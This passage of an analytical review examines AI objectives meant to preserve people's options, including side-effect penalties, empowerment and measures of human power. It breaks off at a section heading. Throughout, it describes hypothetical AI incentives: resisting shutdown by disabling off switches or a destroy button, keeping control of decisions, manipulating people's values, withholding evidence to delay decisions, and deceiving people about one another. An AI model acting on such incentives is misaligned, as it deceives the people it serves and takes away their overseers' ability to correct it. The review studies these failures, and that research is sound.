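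A more modest correction is to give every view on the list a minimum probability. With a floor of 25%, the loss from closing the minority-language schools would be at least 0.5. But the result then depends on how someone divides the views. If the dissenters split into four groups with slightly different programmes, a floor of 10% each would guarantee them 40% together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that giving equal probability to a set of candidate reward functions works well if preserving options is the only aim. But in a kitchen test with two conflicting rewards, the methods that balanced them best sometimes led the AI to do nothing, although making dough would have served both.

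Whoever sets the figure should gain nothing by setting it low. That excludes the AI whose penalty depends on it, and it is a reason not to let the majority decide alone.

### Influencing the values or delaying the answer

An AI that can influence people's values has an incentive to turn them against an option before removing it, because this lowers its penalty. If it closes the minority-language schools when the dissenters have an even chance of prevailing, the penalty is 1. If it first lowers that chance to 10% by persuading people, the penalty is 0.2.

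The probability could also shift without any such plan. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), assistants pull users towards a stored record of their past values, which would make it harder for a new view to spread.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that can influence what they learn about their own goals. In its main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls this learning process "riggable" because the agent can change the reward function it expects to end up with.

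Preventing the agent from shifting the average is not enough. In a second example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easy. An AI could likewise keep the dissenters' overall chance of prevailing at 50% but arrange for their view to prevail only where it is easy to satisfy.

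Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition is that the learning process be "uninfluenceable", meaning that the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. They give a counterfactual method for making any learning process meet this condition. For the schools, a designer could calculate p from the values people would have come to hold if the AI had done nothing. Persuasion would then leave the penalty at 1. But as AI becomes part of ordinary life, it will get harder to estimate what people would have valued without it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that some influence is unavoidable because any design makes some choices easier than others.

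An AI that maximises QOV also has a reason to delay people finding out which view prevails. QOV is 2 while the question is open and zero once it is settled, when V_L and V_P are both 10. Suppose the AI receives QOV as a reward each year, and people use the bilingual schools, worth 8 a year, until the question is settled. Each year of delay then gives the AI a reward of 2, while people get 8 instead of 10. The AI could prolong the uncertainty by withholding evidence or by helping whichever side is losing the argument.

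A penalty on falls in V_L avoids this incentive if the designer sets the baseline carefully. Suppose A is worth 12 when the majority's view persists. V_L is 11 beforehand, and settling the question moves it to 12 or 10. If the AI were penalized for any fall since the previous year, half the time it would lose 1 for letting people make up their minds. The designer should instead compare forecasts made before the AI acts. The forecast is 11 whether or not the question will be settled, so the AI gets no penalty for letting people settle it. The designer should also discount V_L to today. Then, in the original example, if the region can adopt a policy only once, postponing the choice by a year at b = 0.9 would count as a fall from 10 to 9.

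### Reward, penalty or constraint

A designer could also use V_L as a constraint. The AI would pursue its task as well as it can, but only through actions for which

V_L(s₀) − V_L(s₁) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest loss the designer will tolerate. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the three forms treat the example as follows.

| What the AI does | Reward for QOV | Penalty on falls in V_L | Constraint on V_L |
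|---|---|---|---|
| Removes C at even odds | Gains 3 | Pays 0 | Allowed |
| Removes B at even odds | Loses 1 | Pays 1 | Forbidden |
| Removes B when p is 10% | Loses 0.2 | Pays 0.2 | Allowed |
| Lets people settle the question at even odds | Loses 2 | Pays 0 | Allowed |

Kanwal and Tran favour using constraints to govern how an AI influences people's preferences. In their scheme, the AI tries to improve people's wellbeing, but only through policies that keep certain harms within set tolerances. These harms include conflict between a person's short-term wants and lasting values, and later regret about the outcome. A limit on falls in V_L would fit the same scheme.

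If the term is written as a penalty, an AI will close the minority-language schools when the task reward is large enough, and a badly designed task may assign enormous rewards to many actions. No reward can override a constraint, so a constraint is safer when the task reward is unreliable. But a constrained AI would also keep the schools open even if their budget could save many lives.

The constraint also has a sharp cutoff. With ε = 0.5, the AI may remove B when the dissenters' chance is 24% but not when it is 26%, and forecasts of people's values are unlikely to be that accurate. If the limit applied to each action separately, the AI could divide a large loss into small ones. For example, it could close the minority-language schools in ten similar regions, at a loss of 0.2 each, without exceeding the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total loss from all the AI's actions. A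 penalty doesn't need this adjustment because it adds up the losses automatically.

A designer could impose a constraint that needs no probabilities by forbidding any action that worsens the best available outcome under any listed set of values. This constraint would forbid removing B, however unlikely the dissenters were to prevail, because their best outcome would fall from 10 to 8. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar criterion from earlier research, which accepts only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every reward function. They object that inaction always passes this test, so the criterion would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations.

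*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) found a similar difficulty across eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each is either too cautious to be practical or at risk of allowing undesirable influence. For the schools, leaving out the probabilities gives every listed view a veto, but including them gives an unlikely view little protection.

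## How do existing AI methods measure the options an action destroys?

A designer who doesn't trust any forecast of people's values can treat every possible goal as equally likely. AI researchers built several penalties on this principle between 2018 and 2020, but their purpose was to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so they looked for a general measure of what an action makes impossible.

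### Reversibility

The simplest measure is how easily the agent can get back to where it started. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of bᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach y by the best route and b is the per-step discount factor. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. A reversibility penalty is 1 − R(s; s₀), where s is the current state and s₀ is the starting state.

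Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this penalty fails when the task itself requires an irreversible step. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking an egg. Once it has broken one, it can't return to the starting state and the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so setting the kitchen on fire adds no further penalty. A strict ban on irreversible actions would be no better, because it would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

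The Box gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares, shows the same failure. The agent has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where the box can still be moved, but the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes incur the full penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

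An AI that ran a school system would have this problem from its first day. Nobody can undo a year of schooling, so the penalty would already be at its maximum and would be the same whether the AI changed the timetable or closed every school.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the single starting state with all the states an agent might want to reach. If s′ is the baseline state and S is the set of all states, the penalty is

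d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 ),

where the sum is over every state z in S. This is the average loss of reachability. As in the penalty that Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed later, a gain in one place can't offset a loss in another. Trapping the box in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it now costs more than pushing the box to the right.

Suppose a region has ten minority-language schools, each either open or permanently closed, and ignore discounting. All 1,024 combinations are reachable at the start. Each closure halves the number still reachable, so the penalty is 0.5 after one closure, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after all ten. Unlike reversibility, the measure distinguishes one closure from ten. But the tenth closure, which ends teaching in the language, adds only 0.001 to the penalty, while the first adds 0.5.

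*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that produces a more even scale. It trains a function of the state to rise as time passes while an agent acts at random. Random actions break vases and rarely mend them, so breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. The method needs no baseline, but the result depends on whose behaviour the function learns from. Records of someone who repairs pottery could make mending look like the irreversible step.

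### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured lost options by their effect on goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. As before, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to earn under function i after taking action a, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent then maximises

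R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. It also sets a natural limit on λ in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. If success earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent can earn nothing more under any auxiliary function, so the fraction equals 1 and success is worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes.

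The earlier choice between majority-language schools (A), minority-language schools (B) and bilingual schools (C) shows how attainable utility preservation differs from a penalty on falls in V_L, the value with learning. Suppose the AI chooses the policy, and the two auxiliary functions are the majority's values and the dissenters' values. With all three policies open, the AI can attain 10 under either function. Removing B lowers the dissenters' figure to 8, so the average change across the two functions is 1, the same as the fall in V_L at even odds. If the AI also uses the savings to raise A's payoff to 12, V_L doesn't fall, but the average absolute change is 2. Attainable utility preservation therefore penalises the harm to the dissenters, but it also penalises the majority's gain.

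Turner and colleagues penalised gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to deter it from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Krakovna and colleagues objected, in a 2019 revision of their paper, that penalising gains also discourages desirable changes. A measure of people's own options could avoid this trade-off, since disabling the switch takes an option away from the people who might have used it.

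### The future-task reward

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from an assumption about why side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent receives an auxiliary reward for being able to do it:

r(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and the paper makes it equal for every goal state. Vᵢ(s), the reachability of the goal, is the best result the agent can achieve on that task from s. β is the weight on later tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends. Before then, it is 1 − b, the assumed chance that the task ends at any given step.

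Suppose there are ten equally likely later tasks in a kitchen, each two steps away, and the discount factor b is 0.9 per step. Each task is worth 0.81 and has a weight of 0.1, so the weighted sum is 0.81. Breaking an egg rules out one task and lowers the sum to 0.729. A fire that rules out nine lowers it to 0.081. A reversibility reward would be zero in both cases.

This sum is V_L with goals in place of values. It averages, over tasks, the best the agent can do after learning which task people want. If the agent had to commit to one task before learning this, it would expect only 0.081 in the undamaged kitchen. That is V_P, the value without learning, which the future-task reward doesn't subtract. The agent therefore can't increase its reward by lowering V_P, as an AI rewarded for quasi-option value could by destroying the bilingual schools. But the future-task reward doesn't protect those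 schools either, since they are a compromise and an agent that already knows its goal has no use for one.

### Interference and the choice of baseline

An agent rewarded for keeping goals reachable has a reason to stop people from using things up. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent takes the dish off the belt because no later task could involve it once the person had eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive.

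Their example with two states shows how strong the incentive to interfere is. The world will change irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the change earns more of the auxiliary reward whenever F(0) > (1 − b)F(1), where F(s) is the probability that people will want state s. With b = 0.99, the agent interferes unless people are at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0. An AI with this objective might likewise keep a community from abandoning an old law that it could never restore.

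The remedy in the 2020 paper is to compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. In a deterministic environment, the agent earns min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)) on each later task, where s is its own state and s′ is the reference agent's. It cannot earn more than the reference agent, and it earns as much by following the baseline, so it gains nothing by interfering. This version creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

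The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will enter a room and knock over a vase. The agent should let the vase fall if the visitor comes and leave it alone otherwise, so it needs to know which case it is in. A simulation can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

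"Doing nothing" can also mean several things, and each has a flaw. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent again has a reason to stop changes that other people make. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In one test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for keeping the vase intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, which ends the penalty.

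Turner and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Each action is then penalized only once, but the agent may escape the penalty for delayed effects. If it drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline already includes a broken vase by the time the vase lands. The same problem arises when an agent disables its off switch one step before its last chance to do so. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and b = 0.996, the penalty is 1 when comparing a single step but 250 when comparing with actual shutdown.

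The usual correction is to simulate doing nothing from both states and compare what follows, but this can also fail. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens its front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Similarly, an AI that cut a school's funding could be penalized once for the predicted closure and then have no reason to restore the money in time.

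Krakovna and colleagues therefore later preferred a baseline that runs from the start, although the 2019 revision of their earlier paper had favoured the stepwise one. They rely on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its work, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact instead of for picking the vase up. The baseline from the start is the better choice for value-change options, because many of them close slowly. But the longer an AI operates, the harder it is to say what the world would have been like without it.

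### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

The 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper tested combinations of three baselines and three measures in gridworlds. Reversibility failed in the Box environment under every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility failed in Sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but both did well in every environment with the stepwise baseline. These are best-case results, because the researchers tried several weights for each penalty and kept whichever scored best on a hidden safety measure, which neither the agent nor anyone running a real system would have.

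In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran five tests, including one with an off switch and one with a person in the agent's path. The full method passed all five with 30 random auxiliary functions. Versions that penalised only losses, or that did not simulate later steps, disabled the off switch. When they varied the number of auxiliary functions in a separate test, five were enough. They took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to pursue others.

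In the 2020 experiments, the researchers set β as high as they could while the agent still completed its task. They didn't need a hidden measure to do this. In the Vase environment, a vase stands on the shortest path. The two Soko-coin environments are puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The coins vanish when collected, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects per episode in the other environments.

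| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

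Exact calculation was impossible even with three boxes. The neural network could handle that case, but the agent still misplaced about one box per episode.

Larger tests used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Its levels can have billions of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, judged that attainable utility preservation needed more research before it could work in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward function. They let an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the reward. The designers counted disturbance of green cells as the side effect, but the agent's task reward ignored those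 cells. The next table compares the method with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

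A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation when the agent removed red cells and when it built among more green cells. But the cruder penalty failed when other cells appeared at random, and the agent usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation was therefore most useful where the world changed by itself, as human societies do. Its penalty weight still had to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when the weight was too high.

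One arbitrary goal was enough in SafeLife, probably because destroying patterns interferes with almost any goal. Closing a minority-language school would interfere with far fewer. Suppose one in a thousand auxiliary goals depends on the school, and closing it lowers the best result for that goal from 10 to 8. The average loss is then 0.002, and a random sample of five goals would include none that depend on the school 99.5% of the time. Weighting all goals equally protects what most of them have in common, which may not include a minority's way of life.

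### Work since 2025

Two recent papers continue the earlier work in small simulations. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages the losses an action would cause across several imagined value functions, using a stepwise baseline. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines estimates of reversibility with rolling back bad steps, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two environments. Most of the improvement came from the rollback, so the method helps least where steps can't be rolled back.

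The question has become practical because language-model agents delete files, send emails and spend money. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the formula of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other language models. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. The scores rate things like harm and honesty, so the penalty no longer measures lost options.

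Most of the other work has returned to reversibility, which it now treats as a label on each action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which its operators can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which they can roll back only in part. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 software tools on a five-level scale. Their guard held back the relevant action in all 29 recorded runs with an identifiable attack, while a guard that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. Their guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. They also found that whether someone can undo an action depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since, so a fixed label for each tool can be wrong.

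Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models to ask for confirmation before any action that nobody can take back. They count sending an email as irreversible because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. The models only partly extended this habit to unfamiliar tools. The label is also as coarse as the old reversibility penalty, because it puts deleting a calendar entry and paying for an order in the same class regardless of how much is at stake.

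*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents do more than their users asked. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, agents made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The models are older than the strongest ones now available. The benchmark also measures whether changes were authorised rather than how much they destroy, so it penalises an unrequested comment on a support ticket but not a destructive deletion that the user authorised.

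Relative reachability and its successors need a model of which states can follow which, and few real situations have one. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write such models from descriptions of simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 were internally consistent, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own version. Some of the others may still be correct, because two correct models can divide a situation into states differently. But if every state has equal weight, that division changes the penalty. The penalty for closing a school is much larger in a model that lists ten kinds of open school and one kind of closed school than in a model that lists one of each.

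### The agent's options and people's options

Djaffal and colleagues also point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the agent could do, not what people could do. Suppose an AI takes control of a region's schools from the elected authority. The voters can no longer decide which schools open or close, but relative reachability records no loss because the AI still can. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the takeover if it increased what the AI could achieve. But suppose the AI already ran the schools and voters had the right to replace it in ten years. If the AI abolished that right, a simulation that stopped after nine years could show no change in what the AI could achieve.

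A worse problem arises in the reverse case, when the AI gives parents a veto over its decisions. The AI can then no longer be sure of reaching some states, so both methods count the veto as a loss of options. An AI trained to avoid such losses would have a reason to keep control of its decisions.

In both papers, Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states or tasks matter most. That would correct the equal weights, but the agent would still estimate what it could do for people, including things they could not do for themselves. To measure the loss of people's option to change their values, an AI needs a model of what people could achieve by their own choices. Measures of human power, such as Heitzig and Potham's, are meant to provide this.

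## How can the options of many people, dissenters included, be combined?

If a designer tells an AI to keep options open without specifying whose, the AI can comply by keeping its own. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows why keeping its own options open would serve almost any goal. In its model, an agent chooses between branches of a decision tree, each leading to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could then bring about. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to take it, because its best result there is never worse and may be better.

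The reasoning is the same as for V_L, the value with learning, except that the possible goals belong to the agent. The agent has a reason to survive, because destruction leaves it with one lottery, which it could usually also get by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to it, and money or computing power usually enlarges that set. An AI rewarded for a high V_L over its own policies would therefore have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

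Tarsney also finds limits to this argument. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and no complete ranking by power predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

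People's options raise the same difficulty. A community that only wants to avoid losing its language needs the first kind of power, and a community that wants a particular school policy needs the second. An AI can't rank the two positions without judging which kind of goal matters more.

Power can also be rivalrous, so an AI that enlarges one person's options may reduce someone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all defer to anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. But once people want different things and stop deferring, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it.

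### Empowerment and the bystander

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting states, where mutual information is how many bits you learn about the state by knowing the action. If a ballot decides between two school policies, the voters together have one bit of empowerment. If an AI then sets the policy regardless of the ballot, they have zero bits. Relative reachability would miss this loss because both policies are still possible.

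An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without knowing their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to a coding assistant. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part of a program, stopping where the continuation is too uncertain by a language model's estimate, and to leave the design decisions to the programmer. This method accounts for only one user.

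*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how such help affects other people nearby. It simulates a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it, and boxes can block their way. The assistant moves boxes to help the user. In one version it tries to increase the user's empowerment, and in the other it infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it.

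The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions over the next three steps affected where the bystander ended up, and added up these measurements over an episode. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
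|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant's calculation already assumed that the bystander moved randomly, so that assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander.

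The percentages don't estimate how common the problem is in real life, because the program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user's starting position so that the user would need help. The random assistant is also an unusual baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need that corner. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering, even though it leaves the bystander no worse off than if it had done nothing.

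Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Like a total V_L, this sum can rise even when one person is left worse off.

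### From goals to a person's power

Empowerment measures influence, whether or not people can use it to get what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure based on attaining goals and combined it across people in a way that favours those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham derived a revised version from axioms in 2026.

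The AI first calculates a person's chance of attaining each possible goal g from the current situation s:

C_g(s) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise C_g(s) = γ·E[C_g(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation and γ, slightly below 1, discounts for delay. The calculation uses a model of what the person would do if they had that goal, including their mistakes, and averages over the goals that other people might have.

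The AI then combines these chances into the person's individual power, measured in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C_g²,

where the sum is over all the goals. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. Suppose the only goals are two school policies. A parent who can choose either for certain has 1 bit. If a coin toss decides, each goal has a chance of 1/2 and the parent has log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If the policy is fixed whatever the parent does, one goal is certain and the other impossible, which gives 0 bits.

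Finally, the AI combines everyone's power into one figure:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−xI),

where the sum is over people and x sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. With x = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a person with 2 bits adds 1/4. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the AI gains most by helping people with the least power.

In the full method, the AI also adds up power over time and allows for uncertainty. It usually chooses the action that scores best over the long term, but sometimes takes a worse one. Heitzig and Potham include this "soft" maximisation because the measure probably misses some important aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised it might sacrifice those aspects.

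Soft maximisation is risky where actions are irreversible, because a single bad choice can't be undone. With the setting in the 2025 simulation, an action that reduces long-term power by one bit is 1/32 as likely as the better alternative. If the AI faced the same two options at every step, it would more likely than not choose the worse one at least once in 23 steps.

### How much protection x gives

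The measure can make a person's last choice very hard to trade away. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, so together they add (k + 1)/2ˣ to the sum. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone adds 1. However much power the others gain, their part of the sum stays above zero. The loss therefore outweighs any gains to the other k people if (k + 1)/2ˣ is at most 1, which means

k ≤ 2ˣ − 1.

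With x = 1, no gain to one other person can justify taking away someone's last choice between two goals. Heitzig and Potham chose this value in 2025 and related it to the idea of minimal individual rights. But gains to two others can outweigh the loss if each goes from 1 bit to more than 2 bits. Protecting one person against gains to three others requires x = 2, and against gains to a million others, x of about 20.

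With x as high as 20, raising one person from 0 bits to 0.1 would justify cutting 780,000 other people from 2 bits to 1, which halves the number of goals each of them can be sure of attaining. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

A high x also does little for someone who loses one important option and keeps many others. Suppose a parent can attain 64 goals and loses only the minority-language school. The AI can offset this loss by giving two extra options, however trivial, to another parent who also has 64. This is true whether x is 1 or 20. A high x protects people who have few options, but many dissenters have plenty besides the one they care about.

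The measure also gives little weight to whether power is concentrated. One of its axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. A ruler's growing power counts against an action only if it leaves others less able to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham have not yet studied how people affect one another's power.

Even an AI that favours the least powerful may give everything to one side. Heitzig and Potham find that if power rises with the square of a person's resources and x = 1, the AI gives all of one unit of resources to one of two people. School funding could work this way if half a budget pays for no school at all. With x = 4, the AI would split the unit equally.

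### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham prove several results in small models with one person and one AI. In one model, the person orders the AI to do A or B, but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The game ends when the AI does either. The AI decides in advance how many times in a row the person must state the same order. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if they state the order once, 0.964 if twice and 0.958 if three times. The AI therefore asks for one confirmation. The 2025 version of the formula left out part of the loss from delay, so the AI asked for two confirmations.

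This protects people from their own slips. Heitzig and Potham also argue that confirmation preserves choice for longer when an action is irreversible. The calculation leaves out this benefit because the AI in the example values only the person's present power. An AI that valued later power would probably ask more often. It would still obey eventually, since a person whose orders never took effect could not attain either goal.

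In a second result, the AI can disable either of two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives the person an extra choice, but pausing the AI removes its help for a time, and destroying it removes that help permanently. In most cases the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In a numerical example, a person has a power of 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it. If destruction is a real possibility, the AI allows pausing only when it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven.

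So an AI that values only people's options may still preserve itself, which is the danger Tarsney's argument identifies. Whether it does depends on its own estimate of how much people need it. An AI that overestimated its usefulness could disable the pause button too, and people would then lose an important way to correct it.

The measure's allowance for human error can also lead the AI to remove options. If a person may pick the wrong item from a menu, a longer menu makes mistakes more likely, and Heitzig and Potham calculate the best length. For someone 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item, the best menu has about 19 items. It scores 2.4 bits on the measure, compared with 2.2 for a menu of 40. The AI would therefore favor removing about 21 of the 40 items, and the measure gives it no reason to keep the one that a minority needs.

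Other consequences are conjectures, although the 2025 paper illustrates some with small examples. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to follow helpful social norms and to avoid giving people the means to harm others. They also expect it to gain power by accident. In their example, the AI opens boxes of switches that each control one aspect of the world, but only a minority have labels that people can read. The AI hands over the readable switches, keeps the rest because people couldn't use them, and opens the next box. If each box had three readable switches out of ten, the AI would end up with more than twice as many as the person.

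The AI might also deceive people about one another. In another example, each of two people can cooperate or defect. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one attains their goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 1/3. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With x = 1, the false beliefs raise P from −3.3 to −1.8. An AI with this objective could similarly have reason to mislead dissenters about how many people agree with them, if the false belief made more people's goals attainable.

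The only simulation in the 2025 paper involved one person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The simulation shows that the measure can produce useful help, but it doesn't test how the AI weighs one person against another, and neither do the results about confirmation, menus or buttons. In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig (2025) put "guaranteed" in quotation marks when describing the promise that the AI would not disempower humanity. The promise is relative to the AI's model of the world and to this definition of power.

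### Options that people hold together

A dissenter can rarely change a law alone, so a measure built from individual power can miss what dissenters can achieve together. Suppose three people vote on a school policy, and the AI assesses each voter's power by treating the other two as equally likely to favour either side. Each voter then gets their preferred policy with probability 3/4, which gives them log₂(2 × 9/16) = 0.17 bits of power. With five voters, the probability falls to 11/16 and each voter's power to −0.08 bits. With 101 voters, each has −0.78 bits.

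If an AI abolished the vote and fixed the policy permanently, everyone would have 0 bits. With five or more voters, the measure therefore counts the end of the vote as a gain for every voter, whatever the value of x. This happens because the measure squares chances, so a predictable outcome counts for more than an uncertain one that the voter can slightly influence. A smaller exponent would help, but with 101 voters it would have to be below about 1.12.

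In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest also measuring the collective power of groups, using goals that a group might share. This corrects the example. Five voters acting together can choose either policy, so they have 1 bit of collective power, which they lose if the AI fixes the policy. Even two of the five, voting together, get the policy they vote for with probability 7/8, which gives them 0.61 bits.

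Those two have influence only on the assumption that the other three might agree with them. If the other three are certain to vote against them, the two have 0 bits whether or not there is a vote. Averaging over other people's goals therefore protects a minority's chance of persuading others, as well as what it can do today. An AI that predicted votes from present opinions would assign almost no value to a small minority's right to vote.

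However, counting every group is impractical, because five people can form 31 groups and 40 people can form more than a trillion. Someone would have to choose which groups to include, and could easily leave out dissenters who have not yet found one another.

### Giving some goals more weight

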